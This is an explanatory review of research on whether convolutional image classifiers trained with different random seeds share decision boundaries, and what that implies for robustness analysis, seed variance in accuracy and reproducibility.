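# Do convolutional networks trained with different random seeds share a decision boundary, and can robustness analysis assume it?

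## What it means for two networks to have the same decision boundary

Convolutional neural networks sort images into classes. If an engineer trains the same network twice on the same images and changes only the random numbers that training uses, the two resulting networks have different internal numbers but almost the same test accuracy. They may or may not divide the space of possible images in the same way. This matters to robustness research, the study of how small changes to an input alter a classifier's answer, because researchers often measure one network and draw conclusions about every other network trained the same way.

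### From seed to network

A convolutional network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, the collection used in much of this research, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixel values beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new map, or channel, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. Later layers do the same to the channels of the layer before, and between layers a simple function such as ReLU sets negative values to zero. The last layer turns the final channels into one score per class (ten for CIFAR-10), and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

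Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Each step takes a small batch of labelled images, calculates how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·gₜ, where θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size and gₜ for the average gradient of the error over batch t. The random seed is the number that determines the starting weights, the order in which images fall into batches, and the random crops and mirror flips (augmentation) that vary the training images. Sibling networks have the same architecture, data and training recipe and differ only in their seed. Ly and Gong (2025) point out in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that graphics processors add small numerical differences, so two runs with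 the same seed can still diverge.

A very small change can make two training runs end at different solutions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered one copy, and trained both on identical batches with identical augmentation. When they changed a single weight early in training, the copies reliably reached different solutions, as shown by error that rose and then fell along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. The same change later in training had no such effect.

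Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a non-linear function, swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching two columns of W₂ reorders the hidden neurons but leaves every output unchanged. If σ is ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such transformations, and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that the channels of a convolutional network can be reordered in the same way. A layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ orderings that compute the same function.

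Because of these symmetries, comparing the weights of two siblings cannot show whether they compute the same function, so one has to compare their outputs. Ly and Gong made both comparisons for a 12-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after randomising half of the training labels. When they changed the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the two runs ended in different places in about 48% of pairs, judged by which neurons had died out in the last hidden layer. Yet pairs with nearly identical starts gave different predictions on only about 2.9% of inputs, and that figure did not shrink as the starts moved closer together.

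### Boundaries, regions and distances

Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per number, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the classifier attaches a class to every point. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it for a pair of classes i and j as the set of inputs with equal scores:

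Bᵢⱼ = { x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) }

With more than two classes, the set of points where two classes tie includes some where the prediction doesn't change. For example, "cat" and "dog" can tie for fourth place while "ship" has the highest score on both sides of the tie. The definition in *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) therefore also requires every other class to score lower than the tied pair. Since a tie is one equation, the boundary generally has one dimension fewer than the space around it, as a line does in a plane.

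A decision region is a connected set of inputs to which the classifier gives the same class. Regions can have awkward shapes. The wavelet researchers followed the straight path (1−α)x₁ + αx₂ between two images, with α running from 0 to 1, and found that between dissimilar images of one class the path left that class and came back, crossing the boundary at least twice. (A curved path might still have joined the two images without leaving the class.)

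Boundary distance is the length of the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the class of x + δ differs from the class of x

The length of δ can mean its Euclidean length or the largest change to any single pixel value, and the two give different values of d(x). Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a large network. Searching for a small successful change gives an upper bound, because the search may have missed a smaller one. Proving that no change within some radius succeeds gives a lower bound.

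When the classifier labels x correctly, the change that moves x just over the boundary produces an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training. Each training step finds such changes to the current batch and trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels, which tends to push the boundary away from the data. Paiton and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of Euclidean length 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These changes cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) from 95.25% to 1.91%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 90.83% to 79.93%.

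### Five senses of "similar"

Two networks have the same decision boundary, strictly, if they assign the same class to every possible input. No one can check that, and siblings almost certainly fail it. Researchers check something weaker, and what they check varies a good deal:

1. Equal average accuracy: both networks label the same share of test images correctly.
2. Equal predictions on test images: the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both predict the same class, is close to 100%.
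3. Equal labels on the space between images: the networks also agree on blends of images, where no test image lies.
4. Equal boundary distances: for each image, the smallest change that alters the prediction has the same length in both networks.
5. Equal nearest directions of error: that smallest change also points the same way, so a single change carries the image over both boundaries.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong. Identical predictions on every test image imply identical accuracy, but the other items do not imply one another so neatly. For example, two networks could have equal boundary distances at every test image and still label points farther from those images differently. For robustness work, it matters more that agreement on an easy measurement does not imply agreement on a more demanding one.

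Two networks can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong. If each gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, each misses 500, and these may be the same 500 images or 500 different ones. In general, the disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023), so here it can be anything from 0 to 10%. Networks trained with different seeds fall near the middle of this range. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) and found that the disagreement rate nearly equals the test error, which for the two networks above would mean disagreeing on about 500 images. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this relation. The relation depends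 on a per-input probability p(x), which Jordan uses in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) and which here is the share of all possible seeds whose network gets image x wrong.

Two networks that agree on test images can still disagree on much of the space between those images. Suppose both networks correctly label two images of different classes. If, along the straight path from one image to the other, network A switches class a fifth of the way and network B four fifths of the way, they disagree on 60% of the path. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that high agreement may simply reflect easy inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to magnify the differences between networks. The terms used in this literature can obscure the difference between agreeing on data points and sharing a boundary. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei and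 colleagues, 2022) defines "decision boundary variability" as the rate at which two training runs disagree on data points. This is one minus the agreement rate and doesn't measure where the boundary lies. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) goes further by comparing labels across whole planes through three images, with a reproducibility score for the share of points on which two networks agree.

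Two networks can agree almost everywhere on a plane and still have boundaries at very different distances from an image. For example, a unit square could represent a slice of image space, with one image at the point (0.3, 0.5). Network A assigns the image's class to everything left of the vertical line at 0.7 and another class to everything right of it. Network B does the same, except that a spike of the other class, 0.01 wide and 0.35 long, runs from the line straight towards the image. The networks disagree only inside the spike, which has an area of 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, so they agree on 99.65% of the square. But the distance from the image to the boundary is 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B. A comparison on a grid of 50 by 50 points might show no difference, because the grid's rows are about 0.02 apart and the spike fits between them.

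Real boundaries may not have spikes. Paiton and colleagues measured the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which they take as evidence against sharp protrusions as the cause of adversarial examples. Even without spikes, two networks can agree on almost all random points around an image while their boundaries lie at different distances from it, because the image has so many dimensions. Suppose networks A and B have perfectly flat, parallel boundaries at distances of 0.4 and 0.2 from an image with 3,072 dimensions. A random step of length 5 typically moves the image only about 5/√3072 ≈ 0.09 towards or away from either boundary, so it crosses A's boundary about five times in a million and B's about 1.3% of the time. The networks therefore agree on nearly 99% of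 random points at that range, although B's boundary is twice as close as A's.

Networks trained with different seeds can have nearly the same accuracy but very different certified robustness, which is the share of test inputs for which a program proves that no change within a given size alters the prediction. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For one size of change, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The program stops after five minutes, so a missing proof does not establish that the boundary is close to the input, but such a wide spread makes it unlikely that equal accuracy brings equal robustness.

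Two networks' boundaries can be equally far from an image but in different directions. Suppose a network C divides the unit square with the same vertical line but has no spike from the right. Instead, a strip of the other class, 0.01 wide and 0.45 long, comes down from the top edge and stops 0.05 short of the image. The image is as far from C's boundary as from B's, and the two networks disagree on just 0.8% of the square. But moving the image slightly more than 0.05 to the right changes B's answer and not C's. This adversarial example is said not to transfer, because it was made for B and does not fool C. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similarity measure based on transfer, which takes images that both networks classify correctly, builds adversarial examples from each network, and counts how often they fool the other. Transfer is indirect evidence about direction, because a large enough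 push can cross both boundaries even when their nearest points lie in different directions.

### The assumption in its two directions

The assumption that networks trained with different seeds share a decision boundary enters robustness research in two ways. Some researchers measure a single network and report the result as a property of the architecture or the training method. Paiton and colleagues did this explicitly when they called one seed per CIFAR-10 model "sufficiently representative", based on checks with five seeds on MNIST. Other researchers train several copies of a classifier with different seeds and use them to predict how a particular network will behave, including on a particular image.

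These uses need different kinds of similarity. The average boundary distance over 100 images can be nearly the same for every seed even if the distance for each image varies from seed to seed. A stable average would be enough to support a claim about a training method, but not to predict whether a particular change to an image will fool a particular network.

Analysts want to assume a shared decision boundary because every extra seed requires another training run and another round of measurement. At five minutes per proof, Le and Cao's method can take 83 hours to test 100 images on ten networks at a single perturbation size. Another reason is that an outside auditor or attacker often has no access to the deployed network's weights.

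## Comparing decision regions on planes through three images

The main evidence that networks trained with different seeds divide image space alike comes from Somepalli et al. (2022), who mapped decision regions and compared the maps from separate training runs. Two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seed gave the same class to about 84% of the points on an average map. This similarity broke down at some network sizes, so the study supports the shared-boundary assumption for some networks but not all.

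### Drawing the maps

A map has two dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the researchers mapped flat slices. They drew three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, at random from the training set and took the plane that passes through all three. Write v for the step from x₁ to x₂, and u for the part of the step from x₁ to x₃ that is perpendicular to v. Every point on the plane then has the form

x = x₁ + αv + βu

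Setting both α and β to 0 gives x₁, setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives x₂, and x₃ lies somewhere on the line β = 1. Each point is an image made from a weighted blend of the three originals, and the map colours it by the class the network assigns to it. The maps run from −0.1 to 1.1 in each direction, with a longer range for α where x₃ would otherwise fall outside.

Why use real images at all? Planes through random pixels would show very little, and Somepalli and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let f be the network's confidence in one class, a number between 0 and 1, for images with n pixel values that also run from 0 to 1. Suppose that f changes slowly from image to image:

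|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)·‖x − y‖

The two most distant images possible are √n apart, so L is the largest change in confidence that this rate would allow between them. For an image of random pixels, f then lies within t of its median value with a probability of at least

1 − L·exp(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

With n = 3,072, L = 10 and t = 0.2, this is more than 99%. Roughly speaking, each random pixel raises or lowers the confidence a little, and thousands of these independent changes mostly cancel.

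The guarantee is weak because an ordinary network's confidence can change quickly in some places. If a change of length 0.25 can take the confidence from nearly 1 to below 0.5, as adversarial examples suggest, L has to be about 110 or more, and the formula then guarantees nothing. The researchers' maps of random images are better evidence, and they showed large, uniform regions. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, classified all of the random images as birds, while a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, classified them as frogs or automobiles. Comparing two networks on such planes would mostly show whether they had the same fallback class, and would reveal nothing about how they separate cats from dogs.

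### Scoring the resemblance

To turn pairs of maps into a number, Somepalli and colleagues labelled 2,500 points on each plane with both networks and repeated this for 500 planes, which makes 1.25 million points. The reproducibility score is the average share of points on which the two networks agree:

R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over planes of |{x in S : class of x under θ₁ = class of x under θ₂}| / |S|

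Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks and S is the set of points sampled on a plane. For each pairing of architectures, the researchers computed the score across five training runs.

They describe the score as "intersection over union", but it is the share of points on which two networks agree. A true intersection over union would treat each network's map as a set of point-and-label pairs and divide the number of pairs in both maps by the number in either. If the networks agree on a share a of the points, that ratio is a/(2 − a), so the ResNet-18 score of 83.74% would become only 72.0%. Someone who took the name literally would wrongly conclude from the 83.74% score that the maps agree on 91% of their points.

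### Architecture, optimiser and width

The study covered four convolutional networks: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and WideResNet, a ResNet with many more channels per layer. It also covered a small ViT, an MLP-Mixer (which cuts the image into patches like the ViT but combines them with fully connected layers) and a plain fully connected network with five hidden layers.

The convolutional networks produced similar maps, even across architectures. ResNet, DenseNet and VGG had very similar regions, although only the first two have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers. The other designs differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. For example, on one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the ViT and the MLP-Mixer repeatedly produced an "automobile" region that no convolutional network had. The fully connected network's regions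 were the most fragmented.

The researchers also compared training methods. SGD is the method described earlier, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each step's gradient at nearby weights where the error is higher, so it favours solutions in which small changes to the weights barely affect the error. All figures below are percentages.

| Network | Score, Adam | Score, SGD | Score, SGD + SAM | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SGD + SAM |
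|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81 | 83.74 | 87.22 | 93.04 | 95.30 | 95.68 |
| VGG | 81.19 | 80.92 | 84.21 | 92.87 | 93.13 | 93.90 |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80 | 66.51 | 68.06 | 82.22 | 82.04 | 82.18 |
| ViT | 69.55 | 75.13 | 75.19 | 70.89 | 75.49 | 74.72 |

SAM gave the highest score for every network, though for the ViT the gain over plain SGD was only 0.06 points. The researchers also say that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam. That is true of ResNet-18 and the ViT in their table, but VGG and the MLP-Mixer scored slightly higher with Adam. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so gaps of about a point are hard to interpret. The 7.4-point gap between ResNet-18 with Adam and with SAM is large enough to matter, so the similarity between networks trained with different seeds depends on the training recipe, and a figure for one recipe can't be assumed to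 hold for another.

Wider convolutional networks tended to score higher. The widest, a 28-layer WideResNet with 30 times the usual number of channels, scored 86.61%, compared with 83.74% for ResNet-18. The paper says at one point that wide architectures produce "nearly identical models across training runs", but this is too strong, because two runs of even the widest network disagree on 13% of the points. The advantage of wider networks does fit later evidence from a different measurement. When Kwok and colleagues disturbed the starting weights of ResNets on CIFAR-10, a wide and shallow design was the most stable of the variants they tried. Increasing the step size more slowly at the start of training made it more stable, but the runs still diverged.

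Distillation, which trains a "student" network on the outputs of a trained "teacher", can also make two networks' decision regions more alike. Somepalli and colleagues compared each teacher with its student and with a normally trained network that had the student's architecture and starting weights. In almost every combination, the distilled student's regions were closer to the teacher's. Training on the teacher's outputs can therefore remove a good part of the difference between two networks' regions, while matching starting weights alone does not.

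### Networks that can barely fit their labels

The networks in the table are large for their task. Somepalli and colleagues also tested smaller ones by varying the width setting k of ResNet-18 from 1 to the standard 64. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so a network with k = 10 has about a fortieth of the standard network's weights. They trained each network with Adam for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. One group of networks learned from the correct labels, and another learned with random wrong labels on 20% of the training images, which were the same in every run.

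In the group with wrong labels, the test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak near k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. On the map of an example plane, a typical network at k = 4 fitted only one of the three images, and its confidence was low. At k = 10 it fitted all three, but the map was fragmented into many small pieces. The map was much less fragmented by k = 20, and at k = 64 the regions were large and smooth. These changes were much milder in networks trained on correct labels.

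The researchers computed a fragmentation score, which is the number of connected single-class regions on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. This score measures something different from reproducibility. A map with three clean regions scores 3. Adding 20 specks that cover 1% of its area raises the score to 23 but lowers the agreement with the clean map by only one percentage point.

Fragmentation rose and reproducibility fell at the same network widths. Fragmentation peaked sharply near k = 10 with wrong labels and slightly near k = 7 with correct ones. Reproducibility was high for very narrow and very wide networks and dropped near the threshold. It dropped there even with correct labels, though not enough to produce a peak in test error. The same drop appeared when the researchers kept the starting weights fixed and changed only the order of the training data. Near the threshold, the fragments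 were therefore in different places in different runs, so a map of one network's decision regions was a poor guide to another's.

A simpler case shows why the threshold is unstable. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points with different x values. If the points lie at x = 1.0 and x = 1.1, an error of 0.1 in the height of the right-hand point changes the slope by 1 and moves the line at x = 3 by 2, twenty times the original error. With many points, a fitted line averages out such errors. With many more adjustable numbers than points, countless curves pass through all the data, and the training method can settle on a smooth one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains double descent in a similar way, with variance that explodes when a model has just enough freedom to fit its sample and can shrink again when it has more. *Deep Learning Theory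 through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists can characterise the peak rigorously for linear regression and a few related models, but that deep networks are more complicated.

In simple models, test error peaks at the size where training error first reaches zero. But in the ResNet-18 experiment, Somepalli and colleagues found that at k = 10 the networks had fitted most of the correctly labelled images but not all of the mislabelled ones, and training error reached zero only at a much larger width. Classical theory also studies variation that comes from drawing a different training sample. Here only the seed changed, so the instability bears directly on siblings.

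Somepalli and colleagues favour the explanation that wrong labels make the peak much worse because the boundary oscillates in places where no training image requires it, as a network with too few weights fits awkward labels. Another possible explanation is that the network forms a pocket of the wrong class around every mislabelled image, and test images fall into the pockets. The researchers give two reasons for preferring the first. The widest networks also fit almost all of the wrong labels, yet their maps have far fewer pieces, so fitting those labels doesn't require the extra regions. The pockets also grow as the error falls, whereas bigger pockets ought to cause more errors if the second explanation were right. The researchers measured how far 5,000 images lay from the edge of their region in random directions, and beyond k = 10 this distance increased with width, even for the mislabelled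 images. On the maps, a mislabelled image sits right beside a boundary at k = 10 and in the middle of its own region at k = 64.

This argument seems sound but limited, because the distance to the boundary in random directions is usually much longer than the distance to its nearest point. A pocket could get wider in most directions without getting wider in its narrowest one. The growing distances show that mislabelled images moved away from the bulk of the surrounding region, but not whether they also became harder to attack.

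Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the fragmentation experiment with a different convolutional network. They used four layers, varied the width from k = 4 to k = 64, and randomly reassigned the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Fragmentation again rose and fell with the test error. The same pattern appeared on planes through the outputs of the hidden layers, with fewer pieces in deeper layers. Large weights did not explain the pattern. The researchers averaged the piece counts over three seeds, which supports the idea that the amount of fragmentation is a repeatable property of an architecture and dataset. An average count does not show whether the pieces lie in the same places, so the evidence for the drop in reproducibility still comes mainly from the original study.

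Mouton and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts how well a network classifies new images. On a public benchmark of trained networks, the number of fragments scored 17.0 on average over the held-out tasks, compared with 27.3 for the best existing measure. A version that measured the area covered by classes other than those of the three images did much better, scoring 25.9.

The count also depends on the map being flat. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) took sets of four images that a network assigned to one class, joined each set in a loop that stayed inside the class, and looked for a surface that filled the loop without leaving the class. They used six networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For ResNet-50, the simplest surface between the four images stayed in the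 class in only 15.9% of 1,000 trials. When they let the surface bend around patches assigned to other classes, they could fill every loop for all six networks, at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. Pieces that look separate on a flat map may therefore join up outside the plane, so the fragmentation score is best read as a description of the slice, not a count of the regions in image space.

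### Disagreement between runs and test error

Both descents in the ResNet-18 experiment suggest that networks trained with different seeds agree more when they are more accurate. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, by Lei and colleagues, examines that relation without using planes. It defines "algorithm decision boundary variability" (AV) as the rate at which training runs disagree, averaged over images from the same source as the training data. To get enough new images, the researchers generated 100,000 artificial CIFAR pictures, and they trained ten copies of each network. AV and test error rose and fell together in nearly all their experiments. Both shrank as training went on and as the training set grew from 2,000 images to 50,000. With 20% wrong labels, both rose and then fell again within a single training run. Ranking networks of different widths and depths by AV alone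 closely reproduced their ranking by test accuracy, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9. This could be useful in practice, since measuring AV requires no correct labels.

The link is partly a matter of arithmetic. If p(x) is again the share of seeds whose network gets image x wrong, two independently trained networks both get it right with probability (1 − p(x))², and whenever both are right they agree. The average agreement, 1 − AV, is therefore at least the average of (1 − p(x))². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so 1 − AV is at least (1 − E)², where E is the average test error. Rearranging gives the bound that Lei and colleagues prove:

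E ≥ 1 − √(1 − AV)

Siblings that disagree on 4% of test images must therefore have an average error of at least 2%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because every sibling could make the same mistakes.

The ViT from the plane study seems to be an example of this. Two of its siblings agreed on 86.94% of test images. If they had the accuracy in the table above, both were right on at most 75.49%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 11% of the test set. Such empirical regularities also don't explain why siblings agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that earlier work on disagreement gave no conditions under which independently trained networks must agree.

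### How much the planes can support

At 84% agreement, two ResNet-18 siblings disagree on 16% of the points. Whether that is a lot depends on what it is compared with. In the supplement to their paper, Somepalli and colleagues compared three networks of each type on the unaltered test images and on 100,000 versions altered by changes such as rotation, blur and colour shifts. The table lists these results alongside the scores on planes, all as percentages of inputs on which siblings agree.

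| Inputs | WideResNet-28x30 | ResNet-18 | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 96.24 | 95.96 | 86.94 | 82.55 |
| Altered test images | 84.79 | 84.02 | 78.44 | 69.89 |
| Planes | 86.61 | 83.74 | 75.13 | 66.51 |

ResNet-18 siblings disagreed about four times as often on points on the planes as on clean test images. They disagreed about as often on altered test images as on the planes. The altered images are recognisable pictures of the sort a camera might produce, which makes it less convincing to attribute the disagreement on the planes to strange blends of photographs that no classifier will ever meet. An analyst who sees 96% agreement on a clean test set should expect considerably less once the images change.

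Training on blends does move the boundaries, however. Mixup is a training method that shows a network blends of two images along with blended labels. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup and one trained without it scored 77.4% against each other, lower than the 83.74% for two seeds. (The corresponding ViT figure, 80.8%, is higher than the score for two ViT seeds, which is odd unless the networks in that comparison also had a seed in common.)

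The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret than the maps suggest because the networks differed in accuracy. With SGD, ResNet-18 reached 95.30% test accuracy and the ViT 75.49%. According to the paper's conclusion, the two make similar predictions on test data but have very different boundaries. At those accuracies, however, they must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Some of the difference between their maps must come from the ViT being worse at the task, and a ViT of that size without pretraining on a larger dataset is weak evidence of how well-trained ViTs divide image space. The MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the ViT, at 82.04%, but Mixers trained with different seeds agreed with each other less than the ViTs did, both on test images and on planes. Something about the design or its training recipe therefore affects reproducibility separately from accuracy. A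 cleaner test would compare architectures at matched accuracy.

The more serious problem for robustness research is that these maps can be too coarse to show adversarial changes. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.25 in each of their 3,072 pixel values. They are then about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14 apart, and a map that extends 10% beyond them at each end is nearly 17 across. With 50 points along each side, neighbouring points are about 0.34 apart. An adversarial change of length 0.25, which is enough to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify nearly every image, would fit between them.

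Suppose also that the 16% disagreement had the mildest possible cause, a single straight boundary that shifted sideways between the two seeds. The shift would be 16% of 17, or 2.7, which is more than ten times the length of the adversarial change. An agreement score of 84% is therefore compatible with boundaries that are far apart relative to the size of an adversarial change.

A plane through three photographs will also almost never contain the direction of an adversarial change, which is chosen to reach the boundary in the shortest distance. If the nearest boundary is flat and 0.2 away, and a direction in the plane makes an angle of 88 degrees with the shortest route, the map shows the boundary at 0.2/cos 88° ≈ 5.7 along that direction. The plane could miss a spike like the one in the earlier example altogether. To find out whether networks trained with different seeds share weak spots,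 researchers have to measure distances in adversarial directions or test one network's adversarial examples on another.

Easy inputs also raise the agreement on planes, because much of each map lies close to one of three training images that both networks have learned. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) makes a similar point about ImageNet, where images that nearly every network gets right or nearly every network gets wrong hide the differences between networks. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained sets of networks that differed only in their starting weights and had similar overall accuracy, then tested them on new stimuli such as objects, digits and striped patterns. The average image-by-image correlation between two networks ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on whether they compared accuracy,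 confidence, bias or response time.

### Larger and fine-tuned networks

All the reproducibility scores above come from CIFAR-10, with networks from 2021 or earlier. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between seeds on ImageNet or with a modern convolutional design such as ConvNeXt.

Width may help less on harder tasks. In 2023, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reported that sufficiently wide networks of different widths made the same predictions on individual test images throughout training on CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, and later in training, the predictions diverged. That study compared widths, not seeds, but it suggests that the agreement seen on CIFAR-10 may not hold on a task with a thousand classes.

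Swaminathan and Akgün compared two seeds on the 100-class CIFAR-100. Their small convolutional networks reached test accuracies of 67.8% and 68.3%, and the researchers could fill all 1,000 loops in each. Filling a loop took a median of 7,960 surface patches for one seed and 8,482 for the other. The regions are therefore similar in overall shape, but two networks could have this similarity and still place their boundaries differently around any given image.

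Engineers often take a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own data, so every copy begins from the same weights. These siblings should resemble each other more closely than networks trained from different random weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones when their weights were disturbed, although the difference varied a good deal between tasks. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares networks fine-tuned to recognise North American birds. Two networks with the same pre-training but different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, against about 0.80 for two with different kinds of pre-training. This score compares the visual concepts inside the networks, and Kwok and colleagues measured training error and internal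 activity, so neither result gives the share of image space on which fine-tuned siblings agree.

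## Test accuracy across seeds: stable averages and unstable single predictions

Test accuracy is the easiest property to compare across seeds, and researchers have measured it on hundreds of thousands of networks. It barely changes with the seed, even when two networks classify thousands of images differently. The statistics that explain this also determine what an analyst can learn about one network from a seed ensemble, a set of networks trained with different seeds whose outputs the analyst pools or compares.

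### How far accuracy moves

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, and then with 500 seeds for twice as long to check that the results had settled. Training on ImageNet from scratch would have exceeded the budget of 1,000 GPU hours, so Picard gave each of three pre-trained networks a new final layer and fine-tuned it with 50 seeds. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

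| Network and data | Seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels, ImageNet | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
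| ViT pre-trained without labels, ImageNet | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

The extremes worried Picard most. The best and worst of the 10,000 seeds are 1.82 points apart, a gap that computer vision researchers would accept as a real improvement. But the extremes of any sample spread out as the sample grows. If accuracy followed a bell curve, the best of 10,000 runs would typically lie about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. That predicts a range of roughly 89.1% to 90.9% for the short CIFAR-10 runs and 75.3% to 75.7% for the first ImageNet network, close to what Picard found, so the outliers don't need a special explanation. Picard also noticed that the spread stayed the same after the networks had stopped improving, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Later work, discussed below, contradicts this.

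Small training sets produce much more variation. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a small set of object images averaged 57.3% accuracy over 8 runs and 58.0% over 80, with a standard deviation of 3 points in both cases. More runs give a better estimate of the mean but don't reduce the variation between runs.

Many studies still use only a few seeds. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of a recognition system using three seeds each, and their mean accuracies lie between 85.13% and 85.27%. The 95% interval for one difference of 0.10 points runs from −0.62 to 0.82. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, so it can rule out only large differences.

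### A change in the last digit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested which sources of randomness in training make networks differ. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to about 90% accuracy, varying one source at a time with 100 runs for each: the starting weights, the order of the data, the augmentation, and the small numerical differences that graphics processors introduce. Each source alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images. Varying all four at once gave 0.26 points and 10.7%. If the sources had contributed independently, their variances would have added up to a standard deviation of about 0.47 points.

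They then removed all of this randomness and changed a single weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three epochs, and 90.12% and 90.0% at the end of training. Over 100 such runs, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and the disagreement was 10.6%, almost as much as with entirely different seeds. Training amplifies any difference, however small, so its source matters little. A linear classifier's test predictions all stayed the same after a one-bit change, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

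In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) confirmed the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short training runs, changing the seed had a larger effect than altering the weight.

It is less clear when a disturbance has to occur to affect the result. Kwok and colleagues found that a single small change matters only if it is made early in training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, and accuracy still varied nearly as much as when runs differed from the start. The two findings are compatible, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network once, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training.

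Summers and Dinneen repeated their measurements on other networks, with all sources of randomness switched on:

| Network and data | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two siblings disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 6.6 |
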